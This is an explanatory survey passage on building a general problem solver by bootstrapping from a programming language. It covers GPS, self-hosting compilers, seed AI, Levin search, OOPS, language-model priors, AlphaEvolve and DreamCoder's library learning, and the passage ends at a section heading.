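# Bootstrapping from a programming language to a general problem solver

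## What a programming language gives a system, and what it leaves out

Bootstrapping, in computing, means using a small program to build a larger one that then takes over the work. Programmers have done this with compilers since the late 1950s. Researchers in artificial intelligence have wondered whether something similar could work for problem solving. A system would start with a programming language and little else, write programs, keep the useful ones, and build further programs out of those. The goal is a general problem solver, a system that can come to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds its builders did not prepare it for. A programming language is an obvious place to start because any solution a computer can carry out can be written in it.

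### Universality

A general-purpose language, such as Python, C or Lisp, is one in which a programmer can write any computable procedure. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's imaginary machine of 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a universal one can do the job of any other Turing machine, given a description of it. General-purpose languages have the same power, which is why programmers also call them Turing-complete. The lecture notes *Turing and Turing Machines* give an informal version of the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that the procedures we would call effective are exactly the ones a Turing machine can carry out. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective procedure" has no exact definition, but nobody has found a counterexample.

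All general-purpose languages can express the same procedures, because a programmer can always write an interpreter for one inside another. A new language can make some programs shorter, faster or easier to write, but it never makes a new procedure computable.

The theory assumes unlimited time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A more important omission for problem solving is that a language's definition fixes what every program in it does, but not which program to write. Python's few dozen keywords are enough to write a program that plays strong chess or one that resigns on the first move, and nothing in the language's definition makes one better than the other. The computer scientist Alan Perlis (1982) warned of the "Turing tar-pit", where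 programmers can do anything but nothing worth doing is easy, even though they already know what they want to build.

The system therefore needs a way to choose a program. The simplest is program search, which generates candidate programs and tests them until one solves the task. The system's prior is the probability it assigns to each candidate before testing. If it tests the most probable candidates first, a good prior helps it find the right program early. At first the candidates consist only of primitives, the operations built into the language, such as adding two numbers or taking the first item of a list. The system can also keep a program as a tool, which later programs can call in one step. Its library is the set of tools it has kept. With a sorting routine in the library, "sort the list and take the last item" takes two steps instead of perhaps twenty.

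A representation is the vocabulary of concepts in which a system states problems and solutions. A program can receive the same sliding-tile puzzle as a field of coloured dots or as a grid of numbered tiles. Searching for a solution may be hopeless with the dots but easy with the tiles, even though the puzzle and the programming language are the same.

### The General Problem Solver

The term "general problem solver" comes from the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of it. GPS compared its current object with the goal object, picked a difference between them, and looked in a table for an operator likely to reduce it. If the operator did not fit the current object, GPS set a subgoal of changing the object until it did. It repeated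 this process until the current object matched the goal or there was nothing left to try.

GPS was general in the sense that nothing in that procedure refers to logic or puzzles. But programmers had to supply the objects, the differences, the operators and the table. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version whose core, which was the same for every task, took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. To this the programmers had added about 2,100 words for symbolic logic and 900 for the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat for two. This version could attempt only those two kinds of problem.

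Newell also worked through what it would take to add a third kind of problem, trigonometric identities. Someone would have to write new routines for reading in and printing formulas, a new list of operators, a new table, and a simplifying routine, which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. Even a small decision, such as whether the minus sign takes one operand or two, affected which other parts GPS would need. Trigonometry was the easy case, since Newell had picked it for its similarity to logic. He expected chess to be much more intricate.

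Later work in this tradition kept the division of labour. *Problem Solving*, an abstract from the Information Sciences Institute in California, defines a problem solver as a system that receives a problem together with a problem space, meaning the legal states and the operators that lead from one to another. In a stricter sense, a general problem solver has to set up the space itself, at least for the kinds of problem its builders never thought of, which GPS could not do.

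### Compilers that compile themselves

The usual model for growth from a small start is the compiler, the program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Suppose someone invents a language and wants to write its compiler in the new language itself. Nothing exists yet that could run such a compiler. Jakubovic and Petricek (2022), in *Ascending the Ladder to Self-Sustainability*, set out the way round this, using an imaginary language called NovLang:

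1. The author designs NovLang.
2. The author writes, in NovLang, a compiler for NovLang.
3. The author translates that compiler by hand into an existing language such as C, and builds it.
4. The C version compiles the NovLang source from step 2.
5. The result is a working NovLang compiler whose source is in NovLang.
6. The author throws the C version away.

Tim Hart and Mike Levin bootstrapped a Lisp compiler at MIT in 1962. They already had a Lisp interpreter, so they ran their compiler inside it and improved the compiler until it could compile its own source.

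After that point, programmers can use each improvement to make further ones. A compiler that produces faster code can produce a faster version of itself, and programmers can use features added in one version to write the next. Jakubovic and Petricek want the same for whole programming environments. If programmers add a way of entering formulas in ordinary mathematical notation, they can use it to rewrite the environment's code for laying out text and the code for the notation itself. They think nobody needs to know the final design in advance, because the first kernel only has to be good enough to improve itself.

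This process is less like a self-building problem solver than it sounds, because the author has written the whole compiler by the end of step 2. The remaining steps change what it runs on and involve no discovery. The author also knows what the finished compiler must do, because the design of NovLang defines what each program means, and can check the compiler mechanically by having it build itself, having the result build itself again, and comparing the two outputs. If they differ, there is a bug. In the more open-ended growth that Jakubovic and Petricek describe, a programmer decides what counts as an improvement. No one can write a specification like NovLang's for problems that nobody has thought of yet, and a person who has to pick every improvement is doing a good part of the problem solving.

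### Flare

In 2001, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that wanted to build a self-improving AI, decided that existing programming tools were inadequate and sponsored a new language, Flare. Lisp represents both programs and data as lists, so one Lisp program can take apart and rewrite another. Flare was to represent both in XML, a text format of nested, labelled elements in which new elements can be added without breaking existing ones. *Flare vs LISP* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of one module attaching its own data to another module's object, where the language would keep the addition from disrupting the other module. The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped that an AI could then inspect and modify its own source code without its builders having to become compiler specialists.

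The institute did not expect the language to supply the thinking, and it denied that an AI's thought processes have anything to do with the idioms of the underlying language. That August, its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* that "The AI doesn't take its shape from Flare", and listed what would have to exist on top of Flare.

The parts first have to work in isolation, and then together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The builders decide beforehand what the thought will be and which symbols go into it, then debug the machinery until it produces that thought. The machinery has to be general, so writing special code for that one thought would be cheating. The plan then divides into three tracks.

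| Track | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol formation | Programmers code symbols by hand: "three billiard balls", later "three", "four" and "number" | Programmers delete some of these, and the system forms them again | The system forms "number" without choreography |
| Thought structures | A few fixed templates with blanks for symbols | Enough templates for simple plans and descriptions | No templates; thoughts combine as freely as grammatical sentences |
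| Deliberation | Mental imagery triggers one thought that the builders chose | A choreographed sequence of thoughts | Real sequences, without choreography |

In the middle of the symbol track, the builders remove a concept and put the system in a simulated world where that concept is obvious and useful. If the system forms the concept again, it can form concepts of at least that difficulty. Yudkowsky thought the last step, "number", would be extremely difficult. Tic-tac-toe would come well before that. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn the game once the deliberation track was complete and the other two had reached their middle, or, on an optimistic view, while those two were still at their start. The plan also assumed a background process that kept improving the system's rules of thumb, as Douglas Lenat's earlier program EURISKO had done.

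Yudkowsky placed the milestones within three larger stages. In the first, the builders try to achieve general intelligence while the system modifies itself unintelligently. In the second, the system applies its general intelligence to its own design and moves from Flare to machine code that it writes itself. In the third, its skills rise to human level, with more teaching than programming, or it acquires more computing power, until it reaches the Singularity, the institute's term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

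This plan had no working system behind it. The list left out memory and the senses, and Yudkowsky admitted he did not know which of the intended parts were necessary. Still, the plan shows what a programming language leaves out. The first parts are built in Flare, which the system later stops using. The milestones concern concepts and the control of thought, and a language contributes to those only by making it possible to write them down.

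### How small can the seed be?

A system's seed is everything it has at the start: its language, built-in operations, and any model or knowledge that its builders give it. LessWrong's entry on "seed AI", a term that Yudkowsky coined, describes a program of minimal intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code until it reasons as well as a human or better. This approach is attractive because nobody has to build the finished system. Atkins (2002) replied "So we do a seed" when Eugene Leitl argued on a mailing list that general intelligence is too complex for engineers to code explicitly.

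Leitl also asked why anyone should expect to do better than Lenat had. Atkins was less confident here and conceded that even human experts have little systematic knowledge of how to modify software towards a goal, beyond optimising small pieces and following some rules of thumb. The developers of Novamente, an AI system discussed in the same thread, planned to start cautiously. Their system would rewrite the high-level scripts that controlled its thinking but not its C++ source, even though the scripts would at first run about a hundred times slower than C++.

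In a later forum discussion, one participant put the objection more pointedly, arguing that Lisp programs had long been able to rewrite Lisp programs, yet neither Lisp nor EURISKO had led to general intelligence. On this view, storing code as data is trivial, and the hard problem is getting a machine to reason about code.

Another participant replied with a recipe for finding the smallest seed. The designer starts with the complete design of a human-level AI, including all its specialised components, and checks whether each component could be rebuilt by the rest, given suitable inputs and processing power. If it could, the designer deletes it. If not, the designer replaces it with the least capable version that would still let the rest be rebuilt. This continues until the design gets no simpler. The remaining seed may not be good at anything in particular, because it only needs to be able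 to become good at things.

This is Yudkowsky's deletion test again, applied to whole faculties instead of concepts, but being able to rebuild a deleted faculty is a weak condition if processing power is unlimited. A bare language, a routine that tries every program in turn, and some way of recognising success could together rebuild any component that has a recognisable specification, given unlimited time. They therefore pass the test, but they are also the tar-pit. Universality alone guarantees that a small seed in this sense exists. Someone choosing a seed also needs to know how long the rebuilding would take, which the recipe doesn't specify.

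### The two seeds in use

The objector in that discussion also thought machines would need at least twenty years to write code as well as a human programmer. Language models reached that level sooner, and builders can now use them as a second kind of starting point for bootstrapping.

The older kind is a bare language plus search. It has some primitives, a procedure for generating and testing programs, and perhaps a prior that favours short ones. The newer kind is a pretrained language model plus a shell. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and code, which here proposes programs and actions. A shell is a command line that runs them. An agent is a model running in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. The harness is the code around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. In many experiments the model is frozen,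 meaning that its weights do not change, so anything the agent learns must be stored in its files, its library or its harness.

A language model adds a strong prior over which program to write, learned from code that people have written. A system that starts with a language model is therefore far more capable than one that starts with only the programming language, but its progress is much harder to interpret. If a system that began with forty simple primitives, none of them for sorting, produces a sorting routine, it has discovered that routine, whereas an agent that uses a language model may just be reproducing one from the model's training data.

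Judging a claim of bootstrapping therefore requires separating what the system gained from what it started with. For an agent that builds tools, this means comparing it with the same model without those tools, on held-out tasks that played no part in its learning or tool-building. A one-off gain is also not enough, because bootstrapping requires earlier gains to make later ones easier or larger.

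Whichever seed it starts from, a system would have to get through roughly the following stages, though a language model has a head start on the early ones:

1. **Finding programs.** The system gets from a task to a program that solves it, at a cost it can afford.
2. **Keeping them.** It works out which programs, or pieces of programs, deserve a place in the library.
3. **Reusing them.** It picks the right tool for a later task and does better for having it.
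4. **Forming new concepts.** It changes its representation as well as enlarging its stock of programs.
5. **Setting and checking problems.** It comes up with its own next tasks and has a verifier for them, meaning whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge.
6. **Rewriting its own code.** It edits the machinery that does the finding, keeping and checking.
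7. **Working outside programming.** It solves problems where running a program does not settle whether the answer is right.
8. **Building a better learner.** It produces a system that gets more out of the same experience than it did itself.

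## Finding programs: what search from a bare language costs

If every program eventually stopped, a system that can recognise a correct answer could complete the first stage, finding programs, by running them all in turn, shortest first. This would be simple but slow. However, some programs run for ever, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance, so a system that waits for each program to finish will get stuck on the first one that never stops. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that avoids this by dividing running time among the programs.

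### Levin's universal search

Levin's search gives short programs more time than long ones. A program of L bits gets a share of 2^-L, which is also the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin L times. The search goes as follows:

1. Set a small time budget, T.
2. Allow each program of L bits a time of T × 2^-L. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the budget and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Programs whose share is too small for a single step wait for a later round.
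3. Run each program until it stops or its time runs out, and check any answer it produces. Checking counts towards the program's time.
4. If no answer passes, double T and go back to step 2.

Every program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the shares could add up to more than the whole budget.

If the solution takes time t to run and check, it gets enough time once T reaches 2^L × t. All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the total is about 2^L × t. The same procedure works with any prior. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013; first appeared in 1986) puts the search time for a solution with prior probability p at less than 2t/p.

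Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, explained the division by p with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should place the bets with the highest chance of winning per dollar first. In program search, each bet is a candidate program, and the time needed to test it replaces the price of the bet. A candidate with a 1% chance of success that takes one second to test is therefore as good a bet as one with a 10% chance that takes ten seconds.

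The search applies to any problem whose answer a machine can check. To integrate a formula, for example, the machine can differentiate each candidate and compare the result with the original formula.

Levin's search is also optimal up to a constant factor. If the fastest solver for some class of problems is an unknown program of L bits, Levin's search needs at most about 2^L times as long as that program, plus a similar allowance for checking. This factor stays the same however large the problems get. McAllester (2020) concludes in the lecture slides *AGI* that, for any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, Levin's search is already a polynomial-time algorithm if one exists.

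### Why the constant decides everything

The constant factor that theorists usually drop accounts for nearly all of the running time here. In a language with 32 primitives, each instruction takes five bits, so a solution of 24 instructions, a short routine by human standards, takes 120 bits. There are 2^120, or about 10^36, candidates of that length, and a computer that tests a billion a second would need about three billion times the age of the universe to test them all. It could test every nine-instruction program in ten hours and every ten-instruction program in 13 days. A computer a thousand times faster could search programs only two instructions longer in the same time.

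Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, estimated the physical limits of such a search. A computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the theoretical speed limit, might need a minute to find a 200-bit program that takes 10^20 steps to run. A 300-bit program of the same kind would stay out of reach for centuries. In the 32-primitive language, these programs would be 40 and 60 instructions long. Schmidhuber also quotes Levin, who considered 2^500 infinite for practical purposes.

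Marcus Hutter found a search that cuts the multiplying factor to less than five by looking for proofs that a program is correct and fast. But the search for proofs adds a fixed amount of computing time, which may also be enormous.

All these figures are for a search that tests candidates one by one and learns nothing from failures. A method that exploits the structure of a problem may find the same program quickly, so the figures don't show that the tasks themselves are hard.

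Solomonoff also proved that the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method, provided that the prior already contains everything known about the problem. He warned that this does not solve most of artificial intelligence, because someone still has to put that knowledge into the prior. Since search time is roughly t/p and faster hardware helps so little, nearly all the improvement would have to come from raising p.

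### The choice of language

One way to raise p is to choose a better language. In theory this hardly matters, because a program in one language can run in another with the help of an interpreter. McAllester writes this as an equation, where h is a Python program, I is a Python interpreter written in assembler, and the bars stand for length:

|I(h)| in assembler = |h| in Python + |I| in assembler

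Switching from Python to assembler therefore makes every program longer by the same amount, the length of the interpreter. That constant soon stops mattering for a learner with plenty of data, but it matters a great deal for a search, because each extra bit in a program doubles the time needed to find it. An interpreter of only 100 bits would multiply the search time by about 10^30, and real interpreters are far longer. McAllester notes that Python is clearly better in practice, and supposes that this is because it is easier to search. He also points out that building languages in layers can keep each interpreter small, much as programmers moved from binary to assembler to Fortran.

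Once a system has stored an interpreter, or any other useful routine, it also no longer has to search for it. This is why builders supply many primitives at the start. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) implements part of a learning system that Solomonoff had planned, using Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, with most of its standard library. Özkural reasoned that a system takes a long time to discover missing primitives and needs more training to do so.

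Extra primitives can also make the search longer. Going from 32 to 64 lengthens each instruction from five bits to six. The 24-instruction program then takes 144 bits instead of 120, unless the new primitives shorten it. The search gets shorter only if they reduce the program to fewer than 20 instructions.

A builder can also save time by ruling out candidates that are bound to fail. At first, many of the programs Gigamachine generated referred to undefined variables. Özkural fixed most of this by keeping a list of the variables defined so far and letting the generator choose only from those.

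### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, tried to make a computer learn to program by trial and error. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple machine, Herman, together with a Teacher and a Learner. Herman ran a random program of 64 instructions, and the Teacher checked whether it had done a task such as computing the AND of two bits. After a success, the Learner made that program's instructions more likely to appear in the same positions again.

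The machine did learn some extremely simple tasks. But according to Minsky's 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, it took about 1,000 times longer than it would have by pure chance, that is, by drawing a new random program each time and remembering nothing.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, described changes meant to improve the machine. Minsky reports that with these changes, and some useful instructions given at the start, it did only a little worse than chance. Friedberg and colleagues still thought that scoring instructions was helping, since their machines did better with scoring than without it. But Minsky thought the changes merely made the search more random, and so brought it closer to chance. He wanted at least one result better than chance before crediting the learning mechanism. That is the right test, because outperforming the same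 machine without scoring is much easier than outperforming blind search.

Minsky gave two reasons for the failure. One was that changing a single instruction usually makes no difference to whether a program works, so a search that makes small changes wanders without learning anything. The other was the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of deciding which of many steps deserve credit for a success. An instruction that is useful in one program may be useless in another, and it takes a group of instructions, such as a subroutine, to do a recognisable job.

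Larger tasks would have taken even longer. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that Friedberg's method made several hundred thousand errors before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks he could think of. A task made of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. The numbers of attempts multiply because the machine gets no reward until both halves are right at once. If a teacher can check each half separately, the numbers add instead.

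Friedberg and colleagues also found in practice that it helped to split problems into parts and deal with them in order of difficulty. Minsky counted this as a real success, though he noted that it made no use of the scoring. Friedberg was modest about his progress from the start. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quotes him comparing it with that of the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb, on the way to discovering radio.

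### Training sequences

Minsky concluded that a learning system needs a graded series of problems. The system must be able to solve the first with what it has at the start, and each later one with simple combinations of methods it has already found. Otherwise, he thought, it would need either advanced resources at the outset or something like the history of evolution.

A good series of problems could greatly shorten the search for the 24-instruction program. Suppose the program consists of four pieces of six instructions, and a teacher sets a separate problem for each piece. The system finds the pieces one at a time, keeps each as a new primitive, and then searches for the right way to call all four. It has fewer than six billion candidates to try in total, which takes about six seconds on a computer that would otherwise have needed billions of times the age of the universe. But the teacher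 has to know where to divide the program and how to test each piece.

Solomonoff made this into a plan for a general learning machine. After solving each problem, the machine updates its prior by looking for a shorter description of everything it has solved so far. This description gives common sequences of operations short codes, which makes them more probable in later candidates.

Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* gives an example of how experience can shorten a search. A solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has a prior probability of 10^-16, so finding it would take about 330 years. If experience halves the length of its code, the probability rises to 10^-8 and the search takes 1.7 minutes.

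He called the ratio t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem. A trainer who knows a solution can calculate it before starting the search to see whether the problem is feasible yet. If the jump is too big, the trainer can speed up the testing or insert easier problems. One way to design the series is to start from a hard problem with a known solution, break the solution into simpler functions, and keep breaking those down until only primitives remain. The trainer then sets problems for all these functions in reverse order.

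This method helps a machine learn what its trainer already understands. Solomonoff hoped that a well-educated machine would go on to solve problems outside the series, and he considered this the main test of a good education. But in 1986 he acknowledged that very little had been programmed, and the one program written specially for the system compressed text.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

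Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, did build a system that learns from a series of tasks. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) stores each successful program in memory that later programs can read but not change. When a new task arrives, it divides its time in two:

- One half goes to programs that begin with the most recent successful program. These already solve the earlier tasks, so OOPS tests them only on the new one.
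- The other half goes to programs with a fresh beginning, which have to solve every task so far.

Either kind of program can call stored code, or copy it into scratch memory, edit the copy and run the result. OOPS runs each program while writing it, adding an instruction whenever execution requires one. The first few instructions can change the probabilities of later ones, and so improve the search for the rest of the program.

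If old solutions are useless for the new task, little time is lost. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS takes at most about 8k/P, where k is the solution's running time and P is its probability given what the system has stored. The eight is the product of three factors of two, which come from dividing the time, doubling the budget, and undoing the effects of failed programs.

His main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks take more than a billion moves, so searching through sequences of moves soon becomes impractical. Planning programs of the time tended to fail beyond 15 disks. A short recursive program solves the puzzle for any number of disks by moving all but the largest disk out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the rest on top of it.

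OOPS could not get past three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier series of tasks, meant to teach it something about recursion, in which it had to write n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. With this series added, the whole run took about four days.

| Solved so far | Computing steps so far | Time so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | 480,000 | Less than a second |
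| Ones and twos, up to n = 5 | 3 billion | About an hour |
| Ones and twos, up to n = 30 | 31 billion | 0.3 days |
| Hanoi, up to 2 disks | 260 billion | More than a day |
| Hanoi, up to 3 disks | 541 billion | About 3 days |
| Hanoi, up to 30 disks | 679 billion | About 4 days |

In both series, OOPS began with clumsy programs that worked only for small cases, then found one that worked for all cases. The general Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of every instruction in the earlier program for ones and twos, without calling that program. Several of those instructions are needed for a recursive procedure. Schmidhuber estimates that raising these probabilities made the search about 1,000 times faster. Without this, the search would have taken years.

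This is real transfer from one kind of task to another, but Schmidhuber had given the system a lot of help. Three of the language's 73 instructions were specific to Hanoi. One moved a disk, and the other two swapped the roles of the pegs. He also told the system how many disks there were, represented each peg by a number, and raised the probabilities of the small numbers it needed to call the Hanoi instructions.

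He had also written three instructions for building recursive procedures, which call themselves on smaller versions of a problem. All three appear in the final program, where they account for four of the ten instructions. OOPS therefore worked out how to solve Hanoi with tools for recursion that it had been given.

Schmidhuber acknowledges this help and calculates that OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour, without training, if the designer had helped even more by giving it only the seven instructions that the Hanoi procedure needs, all equally likely.

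OOPS also relies on someone else to choose the tasks. Given one hard problem, it doesn't create easier ones and save their solutions for reuse, and solving a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the hard problem directly. As the store of old code grows, useful pieces become harder to find. Schmidhuber went on to design the Gödel machine, which can use OOPS to search for proofs that a change to its own code is worth making. But OOPS is still an exponential search, and McAllester judged in 2020 that it had produced no useful results.

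### A language model as the prior

A language model is an example of Minsky's first alternative, which is to provide advanced resources at the start. Solomonoff wanted a probability distribution that, given a problem description, assigns high probabilities to likely solutions, and he expected people to put in much of the knowledge by hand. A language model learns something close to such a distribution from its training data, whereas DreamCoder learns a prior from tasks it has worked on itself.

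If the model produces a correct program with probability p, it needs about 1/p samples on average to find one, and about 3/p for a 95% chance of finding at least one. There are usually many ways to write the same program, so p is the combined probability of all the correct versions.

In the 24-instruction example, a uniform prior gives each correct instruction a probability of 1/32. If a model raises that probability to one half, given the preceding instructions, finding the program takes about 17 million samples. At 0.8 it takes about 210, and at 0.9 about 13. Each sample takes far more computation than a step of blind search, because a large neural network runs for every token. But even at a second per sample, 210 samples take under four minutes.

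The same arithmetic explains how the method fails. If a program is unlike anything in its training data, the model can give it a very low probability and produce variations on familiar wrong answers however often it runs. A builder who already knows a solution can measure this by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives the solution's tokens, which is Solomonoff's conceptual jump size again. As a safeguard, the system could spend half its time on Levin's search, which would at most double the time needed for problems the model can solve, but that half would rarely find a program longer than about ten instructions.

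Taking many samples also makes thorough tests more important. If the tests cover only a few cases, a large enough batch will probably include an incorrect program that passes them.

### AlphaEvolve

Builders can shorten the search further by having the model improve a program in steps instead of writing it all at once. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better versions and their scores into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models propose changes. The evaluator scores the results, and AlphaEvolve stores the promising ones in a database for use in later prompts.

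AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method for this case, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It gave a 23% speedup to an operation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%.

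Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples are enough for AlphaEvolve, while FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used millions. They also tested versions of AlphaEvolve with parts removed, on matrix multiplication and one other problem. Results were worse with only a small model, and also when every prompt started from the original program instead of from earlier improvements, so both the model's prior and the accumulated improvements contributed.

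The steps help for the same reason that dividing Friedberg's tasks did. If a program needs ten changes and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, getting all ten right in a single attempt takes about 10^20 samples. If the evaluator rewards each change separately, about a thousand are enough. This only works if the score rises before the program is finished. If the evaluator can only report success or failure, the model has to get every change right in the same attempt.

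## Keeping what was found: how a system compresses programs into a library

A system that discards its solutions has to run every search in full. If it keeps them, the search time depends on the size of the pieces. Suppose the 24-instruction program consists of three subroutines of eight instructions instead of four pieces of six. Each subroutine is then one of about 2^40 candidates, which take the same computer 18 minutes to test. Once the three subroutines are stored, the system has 35 operations to choose from, and a program of three calls is one of 35^3 = 42,875 candidates. The whole search takes about an hour, compared with a few seconds for the smaller pieces.

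As before, each subroutine needs its own task, and the order of the tasks matters. If the big task comes first, the system fails it and has to come back to it later.

Stored tools also lengthen every other search, just as extra primitives do, so a system that keeps everything it writes will eventually slow down. With 1,024 operations instead of 32, each choice takes ten bits instead of five, and the system finds a solution sooner only if the stored tools cut its number of calls by more than half.

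The usual rule for deciding which tools to keep is compression. The system keeps a tool if adding it to the library reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions found so far. Solomonoff had planned to update his machine's prior in a similar way. Because the search tries shorter programs first, a library that shortens old solutions should also speed up the search for new ones, provided the new tasks resemble the old.

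### How DreamCoder works

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built *DreamCoder* around this rule. It starts with some primitives and a set of tasks, typically 100 to 200, most specified by a few input-output examples. It then cycles through one waking phase and two sleep phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder takes a random batch of tasks and tests programs for each, most probable first, until it runs out of time. It keeps up to five of the best programs for each task.

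In the abstraction phase, it looks for parts that these programs share. It chooses the library L that minimises

−log P(L) + Σ_x min_p [−log P(x|p) − log P(p|L)]

The sum runs over the solved tasks x, and the minimum over different ways p of writing a program that solves x. A negative logarithm of a probability acts as a length, so the first term is the length of the library and the last is the length of a program written with it. P(x|p) is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it doesn't, so the middle term is zero for most tasks.

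The system has to rewrite its programs to find the parts they share, which are often hidden. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in the conference version of *DreamCoder*, use the example `(* (+ 1 1) (+ 5 5))`, which is Lisp notation for (1 + 1) × (5 + 5). The two sums have no text in common except the plus sign, but both are cases of `(+ x x)`. If the system stores that as `double`, the expression becomes `(* (double 1) (double 5))`. Counting each symbol as one, this shortens the expression from seven to five, but the definition of `double` adds three, so the total is longer than before. Each use of `double` on a single number saves one symbol, so storing it reduces the total length only from the fourth use on.

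DreamCoder finds more interesting functions in the same way, such as `map`, a standard function that applies any given operation to every item of a list. Suppose it has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. Both programs work through the list recursively and differ only in what they do to each item. If DreamCoder rewrites each program so that this operation becomes an input, the remaining code is the same in both, and that code is `map`. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite these programs within the three steps that the system allows. DreamCoder stores these rewrites in a graph where equivalent pieces share a node, so the graph has only about a million nodes and takes minutes to build.

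In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains a neural network to guess from a task's examples which functions its solution will use. A hundred tasks are too few to train it, so the system makes up more. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks. Half of the training data comes from these dreams and half from tasks it solved while awake.

Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely functions at each choice. The library reduces depth but increases breadth, and the network reduces breadth again. If the network can narrow 1,024 functions to 32 likely ones, the larger library makes the search almost no harder.

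### What it learned

For list processing, Ellis and colleagues split 218 tasks evenly between training and testing. DreamCoder built about 20 functions, each on top of earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest item, and used that to find the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest item, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes of search after six cycles. The same program written in the original primitives makes 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

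Text editing gives a clearer measure of the gain, because the test problems came from a 2017 programming competition. Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the 108 problems within ten minutes, taking 235 seconds on average. After training on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6%, taking 40 seconds on average. With the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best entrant's 82.4%.

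Another experiment used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from students' revision sheets. DreamCoder received numerical data that fitted each equation, and its primitives were arithmetic and a few list operations such as `map`. After eight cycles it had solved 93.3% of the tasks in the best of five runs, and 84.3% on average. It first built vector operations, such as the inner product, and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. DreamCoder trained on these same tasks, so the percentages measure how much it could learn to express and are weak evidence of how it would do on new laws. Ellis and colleagues had also chosen which quantities went into each dataset, which is a large part of discovering a law.

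The run that started closest to a bare language had 12 primitives, all present in some form in John McCarthy's 1959 Lisp: a conditional, two comparisons, addition, subtraction, the numbers 0 and 1, and five list operations. Ellis and colleagues added the Y combinator, an operator that lets a program call itself. They gave the system 20 tasks typical of introductory programming courses and switched off its neural network, which could learn little from so few tasks.

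DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks and built a library of 11 functions. It first invented `fold`, which combines the items of a list into one result, and then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined the rest in terms of these two, including a function that measures the length of a list, one that pairs up the items of two lists, and `map`. Programmers already knew that the others can be built from `fold` and `unfold`, but nobody had given DreamCoder either function. EC2, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, built 14 less general functions from the same start and failed on the harder pairing tasks.

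This is probably the best evidence that compression can produce a useful vocabulary from almost nothing. But the run took about five days on 64 processors, nearly a year of processor time, for 20 beginners' exercises. The other experiments started with richer primitives and typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with either its network or its library removed. On drawing pictures and building block towers, neither reduced version solved more than 60% of held-out tasks, while the full system solved nearly all. They also tried storing every solution without compression, which did not outperform the full system in any domain. Across domains, deeper libraries, in which functions call functions that call others, correlated with solving more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). The number of functions in the library correlated less strongly with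 tasks solved.

### What the designers supplied

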